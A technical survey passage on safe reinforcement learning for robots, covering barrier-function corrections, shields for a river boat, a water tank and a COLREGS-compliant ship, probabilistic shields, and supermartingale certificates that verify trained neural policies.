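Suppose the network asks for 2 metres per second at 1 metre from the wall, and the software reduces this to 0.5. The program that trains the network has to record the step somehow, and the three methods do it differently:

| Method | Recorded action | Recorded reward |
|---|---|---|
| Li and Belta | 2, the network's own | the usual reward |
| Cai and Vasile | 2, the network's own | a penalty of 50 times the correction, here −75 |
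| Yüksel and colleagues | 0.5, the corrected one | the usual reward |

The first method records a command of 2 metres per second near a wall as leading to a gentle approach. Training therefore doesn't teach the network to command a lower speed unless the usual reward also falls near the wall. If someone later switches the barrier off, the robot drives into the wall.

Recording the corrected action accurately describes what happened at 0.5 metres per second, but the network still learns nothing about the uncorrected speed of 2 metres per second. Recording the corrected action also causes a problem for algorithms like PPO, whose updates assume that the network's own policy chose the recorded actions. Yüksel and colleagues say their method can be combined with PPO, but their experiments use SAC, which can learn from actions that the policy did not choose.

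The network's lack of information about danger matters even if the barrier always stays on. Cai and Vasile note that it may lead the network to keep the robot at the edge of the safe set. There the robot relies on the correction at almost every step, and a small error in the model can be enough to take it out of the set.

Their penalty is meant to prevent this. Besides applying the −75, the program records that the automaton has entered its sink, as if the robot had hit the wall. The network then learns to propose actions that need no correction. Cai and Vasile give a proof that the penalty doesn't change which policies are best, based on the premise that the barrier function corrects only unsafe actions.

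But the software also corrects safe actions. Driving at 0.6 metres per second for a tenth of a second is harmless at 1 metre from the wall, yet it exceeds the limit of 0.5 metres per second. With the uncertain drift and a multiplier of 2.6, the limit falls to zero at 46 centimetres from the wall. A target closer than that may be safe to visit, but the robot can't reach it during training, and the program records every attempt as a violation. The penalised network therefore learns to stay away from the target, even though the best policy for the formula would visit it.

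Liu and colleagues measured how much a network depended on its correction. A simulated Baxter arm had to move to one region to pick up an object and to another to place it, without hitting an obstacle, the table or its own body. They alternated between improving the model of the arm and improving the policy, and after each cycle they tested the policy from 100 random starting positions, with and without barriers:

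| Cycle | Unsafe with barriers | Unsafe without | Success with barriers | Success without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 24% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0% | 5% | 2% | 14% |
| 3 | 0% | 0% | 14% | 22% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% | 83% | 87% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

In the first cycle, the barriers prevented more than half of the unsafe runs but not all, as would be expected of barriers that rely on a learned model. In the next three cycles, they lowered the success rate, because a correction can push the arm off the policy's planned path. From the third cycle on, the policy had no unsafe runs even without barriers. Its reward was the robustness of the whole formula, including the safety rules, and it trained on the learned model without corrections, so it could learn about collisions there before the real arm had one.

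## A ship whose forbidden actions are blocked by a shield

A shield can work from a finite table of what each action could lead to, which is cruder than the equations of motion that a barrier function relies on. Before training, a program uses the table to find every action that could leave the robot unable to keep the rule. The shield then blocks those actions during and after training. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, tested this on grid worlds, a simulated car, a video game and a water tank. Krasowski and Althoff (2024), in *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea*, used a related method to make a simulated container ship follow the rules for avoiding collisions.

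### A boat above a weir

Alshiekh and colleagues treat safety as a game between the robot, which chooses actions, and the environment, which chooses among the possible outcomes. The robot wins if the game never reaches an unsafe state. The winning region is the set of states from which the robot can win whatever the environment chooses.

The game is played on the product of two automata. One tracks the safety formula, as the rover's automaton did. The other is an abstraction, a coarse finite-state model that must allow everything the real system might do.

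Suppose a boat is on a river two cells wide, with a weir in column 7. One row is still water in columns 1 to 3 and land after that. In the other row, a current runs towards the weir. On each turn the boat either stays in its row or crosses to the other. If it is then in the current, it drifts one or two columns downstream.

The program starts with every cell except the weir and removes losing cells in rounds:

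1. In columns 5 and 6 of the current, the boat can't cross because of the land, and it may drift over the weir. Both cells are lost.
2. In column 4 it can't cross either, and it will drift to column 5 or 6. This cell is lost too.
3. In column 3 it can cross to still water, so this cell survives, as do all the others. The program stops.

In symbols, W₀ is the set of safe states, and W_{k+1} keeps each state in W_k that has at least one action whose every possible outcome is in W_k. When a round removes nothing, the set that remains is the winning region. The shield permits an action if all its outcomes lie in that region:

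| Row | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Columns 4–6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still water | stay, cross | stay | stay | land |
| Current | stay, cross | cross | cross | lost |

A filter that checked only the next step would let the boat stay in the current at column 3, because neither column 4 nor column 5 is the weir. After that, no action could keep the boat from reaching the weir.

In the water-tank example, an open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and up to 1 litre per second flows out. The tank must neither run dry nor reach 100 litres, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The game has 602 states. Its solution forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, since three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres. It also keeps the valve open until the tank holds 4 litres, since three seconds of outflow could remove 3 litres.

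### Any network can sit behind it

Every permitted action keeps the boat in the winning region, and every state there has a permitted action. By induction, a boat that starts in the region never reaches the weir. This holds however the network chooses among the permitted actions, even if its weights are random, its training diverged, or it was trained to reach the weir as fast as possible.

A shield needs none of the conditions on discounts, convergence and network errors that theorems about the best policy depend on. But its model must still cover everything the real river can do, the labels must be right, and the shield must stay between the network and the motors. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) states the result in general form: all outcomes of any strategy behind the shield are safe. (The "shielding" baseline that hit walls in the tests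 of PPO-LTL therefore can't have had a sound shield.)

The abstraction can be coarse, as it was for the simulated car of Alshiekh and colleagues. A neural network with three hidden layers steered the car around a block, moving it 3 pixels per step and turning it by at most 7.5 degrees. The shield's only input was which side of the car, if any, was within 60 pixels of a wall. The car's tightest turn has a radius of about 23 pixels, so 60 pixels leave enough room to turn away. Computing the shield took two seconds. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training.

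Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits the abstraction, a violation could follow no matter what the robot did next, so a shield that blocks too much has an abstraction that is too coarse.

### The rules of the sea as formulas

The Convention on the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea (COLREGS) governs what two ships on a collision course must do. When they meet head-on, both turn right. In a crossing, one ship gives way by turning right, and in an overtaking, the ship behind gives way. In both of these cases the other ship, called the stand-on vessel, must keep its course and speed. If the other ship does not give way, the stand-on vessel must make a last-minute manoeuvre.

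Krasowski and Althoff write these rules in metric temporal logic, which adds time windows to the operators of LTL. With their settings, the crossing rule for the ship that gives way is

□( persistent_crossing → ◇_[0,130] crossing_manoeuvre ∧ ◇_[60,200] ¬collision_possible )

where times are in seconds. A crossing is persistent if it is about to begin and would last at least a minute if both ships held their course. The ship then has 130 seconds to make a clear turn to the right, and at some point between 60 and 200 seconds the two ships must no longer be on a collision course. The stand-on rule is □(keep → (no_turning U ¬keep)), where "keep" is true while the ship has to hold its course.

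A statechart, which works like an automaton, tracks which rule applies and so determines what the network may do:

| Situation | Permitted actions |
|---|---|
| No rule applies | any of 7 accelerations with any of 7 turning rates |
| Stand-on vessel | keep course and speed |
| Give way in a crossing or head-on | verified turns to the right |
| Give way when overtaking | verified turns to one side, which depends on the other ship's heading |
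| Emergency | the emergency controller's action |

The emergency rule has priority over the rest, and the stand-on rule comes last.

One predicate has an error like those in earlier formulas, probably a misprint. Krasowski and Althoff describe an emergency as over once the other ship is behind the agent's ship, moving away and more than a set distance from it. The printed formula requires the distance to be *at most* that value, which is 350 metres in the experiments, so the emergency could not end while the other ship was further away than that.

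### Finding a permitted turn

Eight numbers describe the positions, headings and speeds of two ships. A grid with 100 values for each number would have 10¹⁶ cells, far too many to solve as a game in advance. Krasowski and Althoff instead check actions during the voyage, starting from the ships' current state.

When the ship has to give way, the program first lists turns that change its heading by at least 20 degrees in 40 seconds, so that the other crew can see it is giving way. A turning rate of 0.012 radians per second, for example, gives 27.5 degrees. The program simulates each turn and accepts it if the ship stays outside a safety zone around the other ship during the manoeuvre, and if the two ships would not collide in the next seven minutes if both then held their course.

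If a turn fails, the program adds another 40-second segment, either more of the same turn or a straight stretch at constant or rising speed. It continues until it finds an acceptable manoeuvre or reaches 200 seconds. To keep the search small, it doesn't mix different accelerations within a manoeuvre.

The simulation assumes that the other ship holds its course, as the law requires of it in a crossing or an overtaking. A second check covers ships that don't comply. It computes every position the other ship could reach in three minutes with a speed of up to 10 metres per second and an acceleration of up to 0.045 metres per second squared. That acceleration can shift the other ship by up to 729 metres from its expected position. If any reachable position overlaps the controlled ship's straight path, the statechart switches to the emergency controller. Depending on where the other ship is, this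 controller turns the controlled ship by 90 degrees, steers it behind the other ship's stern or accelerates it away.

The network chooses among whatever actions remain. The program sets the probability of each blocked action to zero and rescales the rest:

π_m(a | s) = π(a | s) / (sum of π(a′ | s) over the permitted actions a′)

If the network gives three actions probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the shield blocks the first, the probabilities of the other two rise to 0.75 and 0.25. The ship must follow a chosen turn for 40 seconds before the next choice, which is limited to the verified continuations.

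### No collisions, but slower voyages

Krasowski and Althoff trained three kinds of network with PPO, ten of each. The only safety signal in the baseline's reward was a penalty for collisions. A second kind, called rule-reward, also lost reward for getting into positions that the COLREGS discourage. The third had this reward too, but trained behind the shield. The tests used 600 artificial encounters that the networks had not trained on, and 49 critical encounters from recorded traffic off the US coast. The results for the artificial encounters were:

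| Network | Shield in the test | Reached goal | Collided | Violations per run | Emergency steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | no | 86.8% | 3.13% | 2.65 | – |
| Rule-reward | no | 90.7% | 2.85% | 2.24 | – |
| Baseline | yes | 44.0% | 0% | 0 | 10.06% |
| Rule-reward | yes | 47.6% | 0% | 0 | 9.96% |
| Trained with shield | yes | 86.3% | 0% | 0 | 6.18% |

Rewarding ships for following the rules barely reduced collisions or rule violations, but the shield eliminated both, including during training. Ships trained with the shield reached their goal slightly less often than those trained with the rule reward, and their runs lasted 647 seconds on average rather than 544.

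The shield protected networks that had never trained with it equally well, as expected from the induction argument, but their success rate fell by almost half. Krasowski and Althoff suggest that the shield led the ships into situations that were rare or absent in training. Any network can be used with a shield without reducing safety, but a network that also needs to reach its goal should train with the shield on.

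The shield lowered the success rate of the unshielded networks by only 2 to 5 percentage points on the recorded encounters, which were easier. Without the shield, there were only two collisions in 490 runs (0.41 percent), so the absence of collisions with it is weak evidence that the shield prevented them in these encounters.

The table shows zero rule violations and zero collisions. Krasowski and Althoff offer a proof that the ship obeys the formalised rules, but not that it avoids collisions. The COLREGS don't define what it means to minimise risk in an emergency, so there was no specification to verify the emergency controller against. For any one network, 600 runs without a collision are compatible with a collision rate of up to 0.5 percent. In the artificial encounters, the other ship also stayed close to a constant course and speed, as the check on turns assumes, which is an easier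 test than a ship that swerves at the last moment.

The proof of compliance also has a gap, because it assumes that the search finds a permitted manoeuvre whenever the ship must give way. The search can reach its 200-second limit without finding one. Krasowski and Althoff acknowledge that they tuned the time limits and distances by hand to make the rules satisfiable, and they leave proving satisfiability to future work.

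### Masking, replacing and projecting

Blocking actions before the network chooses is called masking. A shield can also act after the choice, by replacing a forbidden action with a permitted one or by projecting it onto the nearest permitted one. If the ship is only permitted to turn at 0.012 to 0.018 radians per second and the network outputs 0, projection gives 0.012. Replacement might use any rate in that range or hand control to a fail-safe controller. The quadratic programs used with barrier functions are a form of projection.

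Krasowski and colleagues compared the three methods on an inverted pendulum and a simulated quadrotor, using five learning algorithms and the same set of safe states. All three methods prevented every violation. On the quadrotor, replacement with a random safe action earned the highest average reward and intervened least. Penalizing each intervention raised the reward further, above the average for unshielded learners.

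Projection did worse partly because it puts the action at the edge of the permitted set. The next state then often has few safe actions, and small numerical errors can leave the optimisation with no solution. Krasowski and colleagues would not recommend projection to anyone who doesn't already have a barrier function or a similar controller.

Masking is simple when the actions form a short list, as on the ship. The robot then always executes the action the network chose, so the problem of which action to record after a correction doesn't arise. With continuous actions, their version of masking needs a box-shaped set of safe actions centred in the box of all actions, which many robots don't have. Tests on pendulums and quadrotors that only have to stay balanced are also a narrow basis for ranking the methods.

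### When some risk is unavoidable

The boat's shield treats every possible drift as if it will happen. It forbids staying in the current at column 2 even if the boat drifts two columns only once in a hundred turns. In many settings, a shield this strict would block every action. A probabilistic shield uses outcome probabilities to allow some risk, but methods differ in what the shield's probability refers to.

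Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, compare each action with the safest one available. Let v(a) be the probability of a violation within a fixed number of steps if the robot takes action a and makes the safest choices from then on. For a chosen δ between 0 and 1, the shield permits a if

δ · v(a) ≤ the smallest v of any action in that state

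The shield is strictest when a perfectly safe action is available. The right-hand side is then 0, so for any δ above 0 the shield blocks every action that carries any risk. If the safest action has a 50 percent risk and δ is 0.5, the shield permits every action, even one certain to cause a collision.

The value v(a) also assumes safe choices later, which the network may not make. Suppose a robot can always choose between an action with a 0.1 percent chance of an immediate crash and one with a 1 percent chance. Over ten steps, the safest behaviour has a risk of about 1.0 percent. Taking the riskier action once and then the safer one nine times has a risk of 1.9 percent, so a shield with δ = 0.5 permits the riskier action at every step. A robot that takes it for 300 steps has a 95 percent chance of crashing, compared with 26 percent for the safest behaviour. Jansen and colleagues warn that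 a sequence of bad choices can violate the rule with high probability.

Their main test was the arcade game Pac-Man, with a ten-step horizon and a model of the ghosts learned from observation. In a small maze with one ghost, the shield raised the share of games won during training from 4 to 84 percent. With three ghosts the share rose from 1 to 7 percent, and the ghosts caught the shielded Pac-Man in the other 93 percent of games. With four ghosts in a larger maze, Pac-Man won no games with or without the shield. A ten-step horizon is too short to keep Pac-Man from being surrounded, and the program also loosened the shield whenever Pac-Man stopped making progress.

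Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, limit a more useful quantity, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state in a run, to at most p. They extend the robot's state with a number q, the risk it may still take, which starts at p. With each action, the policy also chooses a new q for each possible next state. The average of these new values, weighted by the probabilities of the states, can't exceed the current q, and no value can be lower than the smallest risk achievable from its state.

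Suppose the boat is in the current at column 2 with q = 0.01. If it stays, it reaches column 3 with probability 0.99, where the smallest achievable risk is 0, and column 4 with probability 0.01, where the risk is 1. The average risk is 0.01, which equals q, so the boat may stay. If it then reaches column 3, its allowed risk is 0 and it must cross. If q were 0.005 at column 2, the boat could stay with probability at most one half.

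Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the limit holds for every policy that chooses from the robot's state and q, so this shield also works with any network. The limit applies to each run separately, so with p = 0.01 a robot may have ten accidents on average in 1,000 training episodes. In the experiments, which included a Pac-Man model with over 100,000 states, the shielded learner stayed within its limits throughout. Two standard methods for constrained problems also learned to respect the limits, but they earned little reward.

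The designer of this probabilistic shield has to know how often a two-column drift happens, whereas the boat's original shield only required knowing that one was possible. If the true probability is 3 percent instead of 1 percent, the risk of staying at column 2 is also 3 percent.

Several recent methods learn the missing information. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) estimates the transition probabilities while the robot explores and computes the shield from them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) trains a critic to predict whether a whole sequence of actions will finish safely, and reports considerably safer training on navigation tasks. In *ProSh* (2025), the formal guarantee depends on the accuracy of a learned backup critic,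 and the theory focuses on deterministic environments. Such a shield is no longer independent of training, because its safety depends on the errors of a function approximator.

### Filters for large pretrained robot policies

Robotics foundation models are large networks trained on images, language and robot actions. They can follow instructions such as "find the TV remote" in homes that were not in their training data. Retraining a model for each new safety rule would be expensive, so some researchers filter its actions instead.

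*Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models* (Yüksel and Aksaray, 2026) imposes an STL formula on a model that picks from a finite list of actions. For example, while the robot looks for the remote, it might also have to reach a charger within 60 steps. A second policy, the backup, only has to satisfy the formula. For each action, the program simulates taking that action and then following the backup for the rest of the time, and it blocks the action if the simulated trajectory violates the formula. It then rescales the probabilities of the remaining actions, as on the ship, which changes the model's output as little as possible in Kullback–Leibler divergence.

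If the backup can satisfy the formula from the start, at least one action is always permitted, because the backup's next action passes the test. By the same induction as before, the robot satisfies the formula whatever the foundation model outputs.

The simulation needs a known, deterministic model of how each action moves the robot, and a floor plan with walls, large furniture and the regions named in the formula, though not the location of the remote. These are strong assumptions for a robot in a home. The test accepts any positive robustness, so the robot may keep searching until it has barely enough time to reach the charger. If a wheel then slips for one step, the robot arrives late. A designer could require spare time, but would have to know how often the wheels slip.

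According to Yüksel and Aksaray, an earlier filter called SafeDec predicts only one step ahead, which they consider sufficient for rules like "never enter this region". But predicting one step ahead may reveal a violation too late to prevent it, as with the boat at column 3. This is a problem for robots whose momentum keeps them from stopping immediately.

*STeP* (Torshizi, Singh and colleagues, 2026) turns natural-language instructions into STL formulas, then enforces and monitors them while a robot arm works. The arm completed its task safely in 80 percent of trials on a benchmark of 49 combinations of tasks and constraints. This is a measured rate, not a guarantee, and because it combines safety with task completion, it doesn't show how many failures were unsafe and how many were only incomplete.

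### When the model is wrong or no safe action is left

Engineers can widen a shield's model until it covers all their recordings, but the river may later behave in a way that none of them shows. In the construction of Alshiekh and colleagues, the robot wins the game as soon as the environment does something the abstraction rules out, and the shield permits every action from then on. If the water tank springs a leak that the model doesn't allow for, the shield may therefore stop protecting it. Defining a win this way makes sense for a proof about correct models, but a real controller should switch to an emergency procedure instead. Krasowski and colleagues describe work by Nathan Fulton and André Platzer that adds a monitor to check whether the observed motion still fits the model.

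Widening the model makes the shield more cautious. If the boat might drift three columns, column 3 is still in the winning region, but the boat can no longer stay in the current at column 1. With a wide enough model, the shield may only let the boat stay in still water forever. A more detailed model lets the shield permit more actions but has more states, and each added rule multiplies the number of states by the size of the rule's automaton. Jansen and colleagues limited this growth by leaving out everything irrelevant to safety, such as which dots Pac-Man had eaten. This reduced one maze from about 10⁵⁰ states to 10¹². They also computed the shield in small pieces, but the largest maze still took almost six hours.

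No shield can help a robot that starts outside the winning region, like a boat in the current at column 4. The designer can only choose a fallback, such as the action with the lowest risk. At sea, the rules can also leave a ship without a permitted action. When three ships meet, the COLREGS may require one to hold its course for the second and turn away from the third. Krasowski and Althoff therefore restrict their method to two ships, and say that regulators would have to decide what a ship should do when it meets several others before anyone could verify that it complies.

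## Checking the trained network itself

Shields and barrier functions protect a robot by overriding its network. Another approach is to treat the trained network as a fixed function and prove that the robot it controls obeys the rule. As Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) point out in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, reinforcement learning for LTL tasks gives no formal guarantee about a trained policy, except possibly when there are finitely many states and actions. This limit applies to training alone, and since 2022 researchers have certified individual neural networks in continuous spaces, some with a failure probability of at most one in a million. The robots were simulated, with known equations of motion and two to five state variables, and nearly all the tasks were to reach a target without entering an unsafe region.

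### A value that would have to rise a hundredfold

Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, train a second network, V, which assigns a number to every state. V is a certificate for a given policy if it meets four conditions:

- V is never negative.
- V is at most 1 at every starting state.
- V is at least 100 at every unsafe state.
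- At every state outside the target where V is at most 100, the expected value of V after the next step is lower than its present value by at least some ε > 0.

From every starting state, the robot then has at least a 99 percent probability of reaching the target without entering an unsafe state. For a guarantee of at least probability p, 1/(1 − p) replaces 100.

The safety half of the proof needs only an expected value that never rises. Probability theorists call such a sequence of random values a supermartingale. Suppose we stop a run as soon as V reaches 100 or the robot reaches the target. Let v_n be the value of V after n steps, or at the moment of stopping if that came earlier, and let P_n be the probability that V has reached 100 by then. Stopping can't raise the average, so v_n is on average at most 1. The runs that have reached 100 contribute at least 100 · P_n to this average, and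 the others contribute at least zero. Therefore

100 · P_n ≤ E[v_n] ≤ 1

and P_n is at most 1 percent. The same limit holds for every n, so it also holds for the probability of ever reaching 100, which the robot would have to do to enter an unsafe state. For the same reason, a gambler who starts with £1, can't borrow and never gets favourable odds has at most a 1 percent chance of ever holding £100.

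For example, a robot in a corridor starts one cell from its dock, and a stairwell lies seven cells further away. At each step, the robot moves one cell towards the dock with probability 2/3 and one cell away from it with probability 1/3. Let V = 2^(x−1), where x is the distance from the dock. The average of V after one step is

(2/3)(V/2) + (1/3)(2V) = V

so it never rises. V is 1 at the start and 128 at the stairwell, so the robot falls with probability at most 1/128, or 0.8 percent. The exact probability is 1/255.

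The strict decrease by ε proves that the robot eventually reaches the dock or the stairwell. With V = 1.9^(x−1), V falls on average by 1.6 percent per step. This is a decrease of at least 0.0158, because V is at least 1 outside the dock. Since V starts at 1 and can't go below zero, the robot needs at most 1/0.0158 ≈ 63 steps on average, although it actually needs about three.

The guarantee ends when the robot reaches the target. A rule like □¬crater applies forever, so its certificate has no target and requires only that V doesn't rise on average. It can't require V to fall by a positive ε on average at each step, because V can't keep falling forever.

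### From grid points to every state

In the corridor, checking V takes one calculation per cell. On a continuous map, the last condition has to hold at infinitely many states, so the program tests a finite number and uses Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast a function can change, to cover the rest. If V has Lipschitz constant L_V, moving a distance τ changes V by at most L_V τ.

Let L_π and L_f be the corresponding constants for the policy and for the robot's motion, and suppose every state is within τ of a grid point. Compared with that grid point, the policy's action then differs by at most L_π τ. The next position differs by at most L_f(1 + L_π)τ, and V at the next position by at most L_V L_f(1 + L_π)τ. V at the present position differs by at most L_V τ. The fourth condition therefore holds everywhere if every relevant grid point x meets a stricter one:

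E[V(next state)] < V(x) − τK, where K = L_V( L_f(L_π + 1) + 1 )

Even at a single grid point, the program can't compute the expected value exactly, because the noise is continuous and V is a neural network. So it divides the range of the noise into small cells and uses interval arithmetic, which passes a range of inputs through the network and returns a range that contains every possible output. It checks V on the starting and unsafe regions in the same way.

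Suppose L_V is 15, L_π is 4 and L_f is 1, so K is 90. If V falls by 0.09 on average at each grid point, τ must be below 0.001. For two state variables with a range of 3 each, that takes about 9 million grid points. A third variable with the same range would raise this to about 91 billion. K combines several worst cases that may never occur together, so a valid certificate can fail the check.

### Retraining on counterexamples

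Žikelić and colleagues search for the policy and its certificate together:

1. PPO trains a policy with a reward of +1 in the target region and −1 in the unsafe region.
2. A program called the learner trains V, and adjusts the policy, to reduce violations of the conditions at a stored set of states. It also penalises large Lipschitz constants, which would require a finer grid.
3. A second program, the verifier, checks the grid. If everything passes, the search ends with a proof.
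4. Otherwise, the verifier adds the states that failed to the stored set, refines the grid and returns to step 2.

The proof depends only on the last check, so it doesn't matter whether PPO converged or how accurate its critic was. The check assumes that the equations of motion and the noise distribution are correct. If the search runs out of time, the result is "unknown", and the policy may still be safe.

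The three test systems each had two state variables, and the time limit was three hours. Both networks had two hidden layers of 128 units. For comparison, the researchers also adapted an older method, which first proves that the robot reaches the target and only afterwards derives a safety probability from the same function:

| Simulated system | Certified success | Older method |
|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 93.3% | 83.4% |
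| Inverted pendulum | 92.1% | 47.9% |
| Robot avoiding two obstacles | 90.4% | no certificate |

These figures are lower limits, and the policies may succeed far more often. The rover's 200 successful runs support a higher figure, but only with 95 percent confidence and for starting points like those tested. The certificates cover every state in the starting region and runs of any length.

In another experiment, the researchers cut PPO's training from 100 iterations to 20, then tried to certify the resulting policies. When the learner could train only V, it found no certificate for any of the three policies. When it could also change the policy, it certified the linear system at 96.7 percent after four rounds and the obstacle task at 80.9 percent after three, but still failed on the pendulum. Much of the method's success therefore comes from adjusting the policy to suit the proof. The linear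 system's certified probability was also higher here than in the first experiment, even though its policy had trained for longer there, so the probability partly reflects how well the search went.

### Reaching 99.9999 percent

A higher guaranteed probability requires a steeper certificate. If the starting and unsafe regions are one unit apart, V must rise from 1 to 100 over that distance for a 99 percent guarantee, so L_V is at least 99. A 99.9999 percent guarantee requires an L_V of at least 999,999, and the grid would have to be about 10,000 times finer in every direction if nothing else changed.

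Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, avoid this by training a network W to represent the logarithm of V. The minimum slope then falls from 99 to 4.6 in the first case and from 999,999 to 13.8 in the second. The last condition becomes

log E[ e^(W(next state)) ] ≤ W(x) − ε

This condition is harder to meet than a simple decrease in W because the exponential gives more weight to large rises, but in practice the lower slope more than compensates.

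They also compute tighter Lipschitz constants. The usual method multiplies the layers' worst cases together, which assumes that one change in the input can produce all of them at once. The new method accounts for how strongly each neuron affects the output. For a small example network, this reduces the bound from 10 to 4.

On the pendulum, the researchers' own implementation of the original method took 721 seconds to certify a success rate of 80 percent and failed to certify 90 percent within half an hour. The new method certified 90 percent in 71 seconds and 99.9999 percent in 137 seconds. It certified 99.9999 percent on all four systems with two state variables, in 42 to 175 seconds on average, although one of the ten attempts on the hardest system ran out of time. Showing the same success rate by testing, with 95 percent confidence, would take about three million runs without a failure.

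### Nine rooms

Temporal logic can express more than a single task of reaching a target while avoiding obstacles. *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2023) combines such tasks with "then" and "or". It represents the mission as a graph in which each edge is one leg with its own policy and certificate. Each leg's target region is the next leg's starting region, so the guarantee covers the transitions, which separate tests of each leg leave out.

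Their test was a simulated robot in a square of nine rooms, which had to travel from one corner room to the opposite one. Random noise affected every step. A single policy for the whole journey sometimes hit a wall, and the program found no certificate for it. It then tried to certify individual legs between rooms, with a limit of four hours for each, and succeeded with nine of them, at 57.7 to 75.1 percent. The best complete route has three legs:

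0.723 × 0.615 × 0.745 ≈ 0.33

This guarantee would allow the robot to fail in two runs out of three. The robot never touched a wall in the plotted runs, so most of the shortfall probably comes from the certificates. The guarantee would be weaker for longer missions, since ten legs at 75 percent each multiply to less than 6 percent. Ten legs at 99.9999 percent each would still give 99.999 percent, so logarithmic certificates could matter most for missions like this one.

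The 2023 paper also tightens the bound. If V falls on average to at most γ times its current value at each step, the failure probability is at most γ^N/λ instead of 1/λ, where λ is the minimum of V on unsafe states and N is the smallest number of steps in which V could climb from 1 to λ. In the paper's example, with γ = 0.99 and λ = 100, the bound drops from 1 percent to 0.13 percent.

The theorem is correct, but it helps much less than the example suggests. The example assumes a slope of at most 5, so V needs a distance of about 20 to climb from 1 to 100, but the square with all nine rooms measures only 3 by 3. N cannot exceed the number of steps to the nearest unsafe state, however large λ is. If the nearest wall is 0.4 away and the robot moves at most 0.1 per step, N is at most 4 and the failure rate falls only from 1 percent to 0.96 percent.

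### Tasks that never end

Missions made of successive legs do not include recurring tasks, such as "keep returning to the charger". *Stochastic Omega-Regular Verification and Control with Supermartingales* (Abate, Giacobbe and Roy, 2024) introduced the first supermartingale certificate that covers all of LTL. The certificate uses a Streett automaton, which has pairs of state sets (A, B) and accepts a run if, for every pair, visiting A infinitely often means also visiting B infinitely often. For "keep returning to the charger", A contains every state and B only those at the charger. For "never enter the crater", A is the automaton's sink and B is empty.

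Each pair needs a non-negative function W of the product state. On average, W must fall by at least ε at states in A but not in B, and must not rise at states outside both sets. At states in B, it may rise by any amount. If a run kept visiting A but stopped visiting B, W would keep falling on average, which is impossible because it can't go below zero. For the charger, W can be the expected number of steps until the next visit.

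This certificate can only prove that the robot satisfies the formula with probability 1, so none exists for a rover with even a tiny chance of sliding into the crater. *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates* (2025) and *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) extend the approach to lower probabilities. The algorithms in all three papers use polynomials to describe the policy or the robot's motion. They handle a wider range of formulas than the work on neural networks does, but they don't verify neural networks.

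The 2026 paper by Abate and colleagues suggests a way to combine the two, because it proves that a critic can double as a certificate. Suppose the robot earns a reward of 1 whenever it is in B, or in a state from which it will never visit A or B again. Suppose also that the policy satisfies the condition with probability 1, and that from states in A the expected time to the next reward never exceeds H steps. Then the function

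W = 1/(1 − γ) − (the policy's expected discounted return)

is a valid certificate. The return rises on average as the next reward comes closer, so W falls, by at least (1 − γ)γ^(H−1) per step at states in A outside B. A second reward design doesn't require knowing which states the robot can never leave.

Training already produces an estimate of this return, the critic, so checking the critic could replace the computationally intensive search for a certificate. But the estimate would have to be very accurate. With γ = 0.999 and H = 1,000, W may fall by only 0.00037 per step, while its value can be as high as 1,000. Errors of 0.0002 in the critic could turn that fall into a rise.

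The experiments use a small grid with known probabilities and solve the equations for the return directly, so they don't test this difficulty. Model checkers can already compute the probability of success for such grids, and Abate and colleagues use one to confirm their results. Whether a trained critic can certify a robot in continuous space remains open.

### What each dimension costs

Discrete-time certificates cover the robot's position only at each step. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024) extends neural certificates to continuous time, so that the robot can't pass through a thin obstacle between two steps. Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Hard Constraints*, scale that approach to more state variables by combining training and checking. They divide the state space into cells, compute the worst possible violation in each cell and use the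 total as the training loss. When the loss reaches zero, the certificate is valid everywhere.

They measured the cost on geometric Brownian motion, a standard random process to which one can add dimensions without changing its form. Every certificate was for 95 percent:

| State variables | Cells | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 607 | 14 seconds |
| 3 | 7,319 | 11 minutes |
| 4 | 61,228 | 71 minutes |
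| 5 | 342,208 | 32 hours |

The 2024 method ran out of memory with three variables. Each additional variable multiplied the new method's time by about 20 on average. If that continued, six variables would take almost a month. An arm with six joints has at least twelve variables (six angles and six speeds), so the check would take about five million years. Four measurements are weak evidence for such an extrapolation, but even much slower growth would make checking the arm impractical.

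The method can also train a policy and its certificate together. Its most realistic test was a simulation, with three state variables, of NASA's XV-15, an aircraft with tilting rotors. The aircraft had to change from near-hover to forward flight despite random disturbances. Training took 23 hours and produced a certificate for 95 percent. The aircraft succeeded in every simulated flight.

For more variables, Kong and colleagues replace the cells with randomly chosen states. With a million samples, they handled ten variables in 94 seconds and obtained a bound of 99.9994 percent. This bound holds only if V meets its conditions everywhere. The samples establish only, with near-certain confidence, that the states violating the conditions make up at most 0.013 percent of the volume. In ten dimensions, a cube with that volume can be 41 percent as wide as the state space in every direction. Kong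 and colleagues state that their method does not rule out such a region, and the policy may steer the robot into it.

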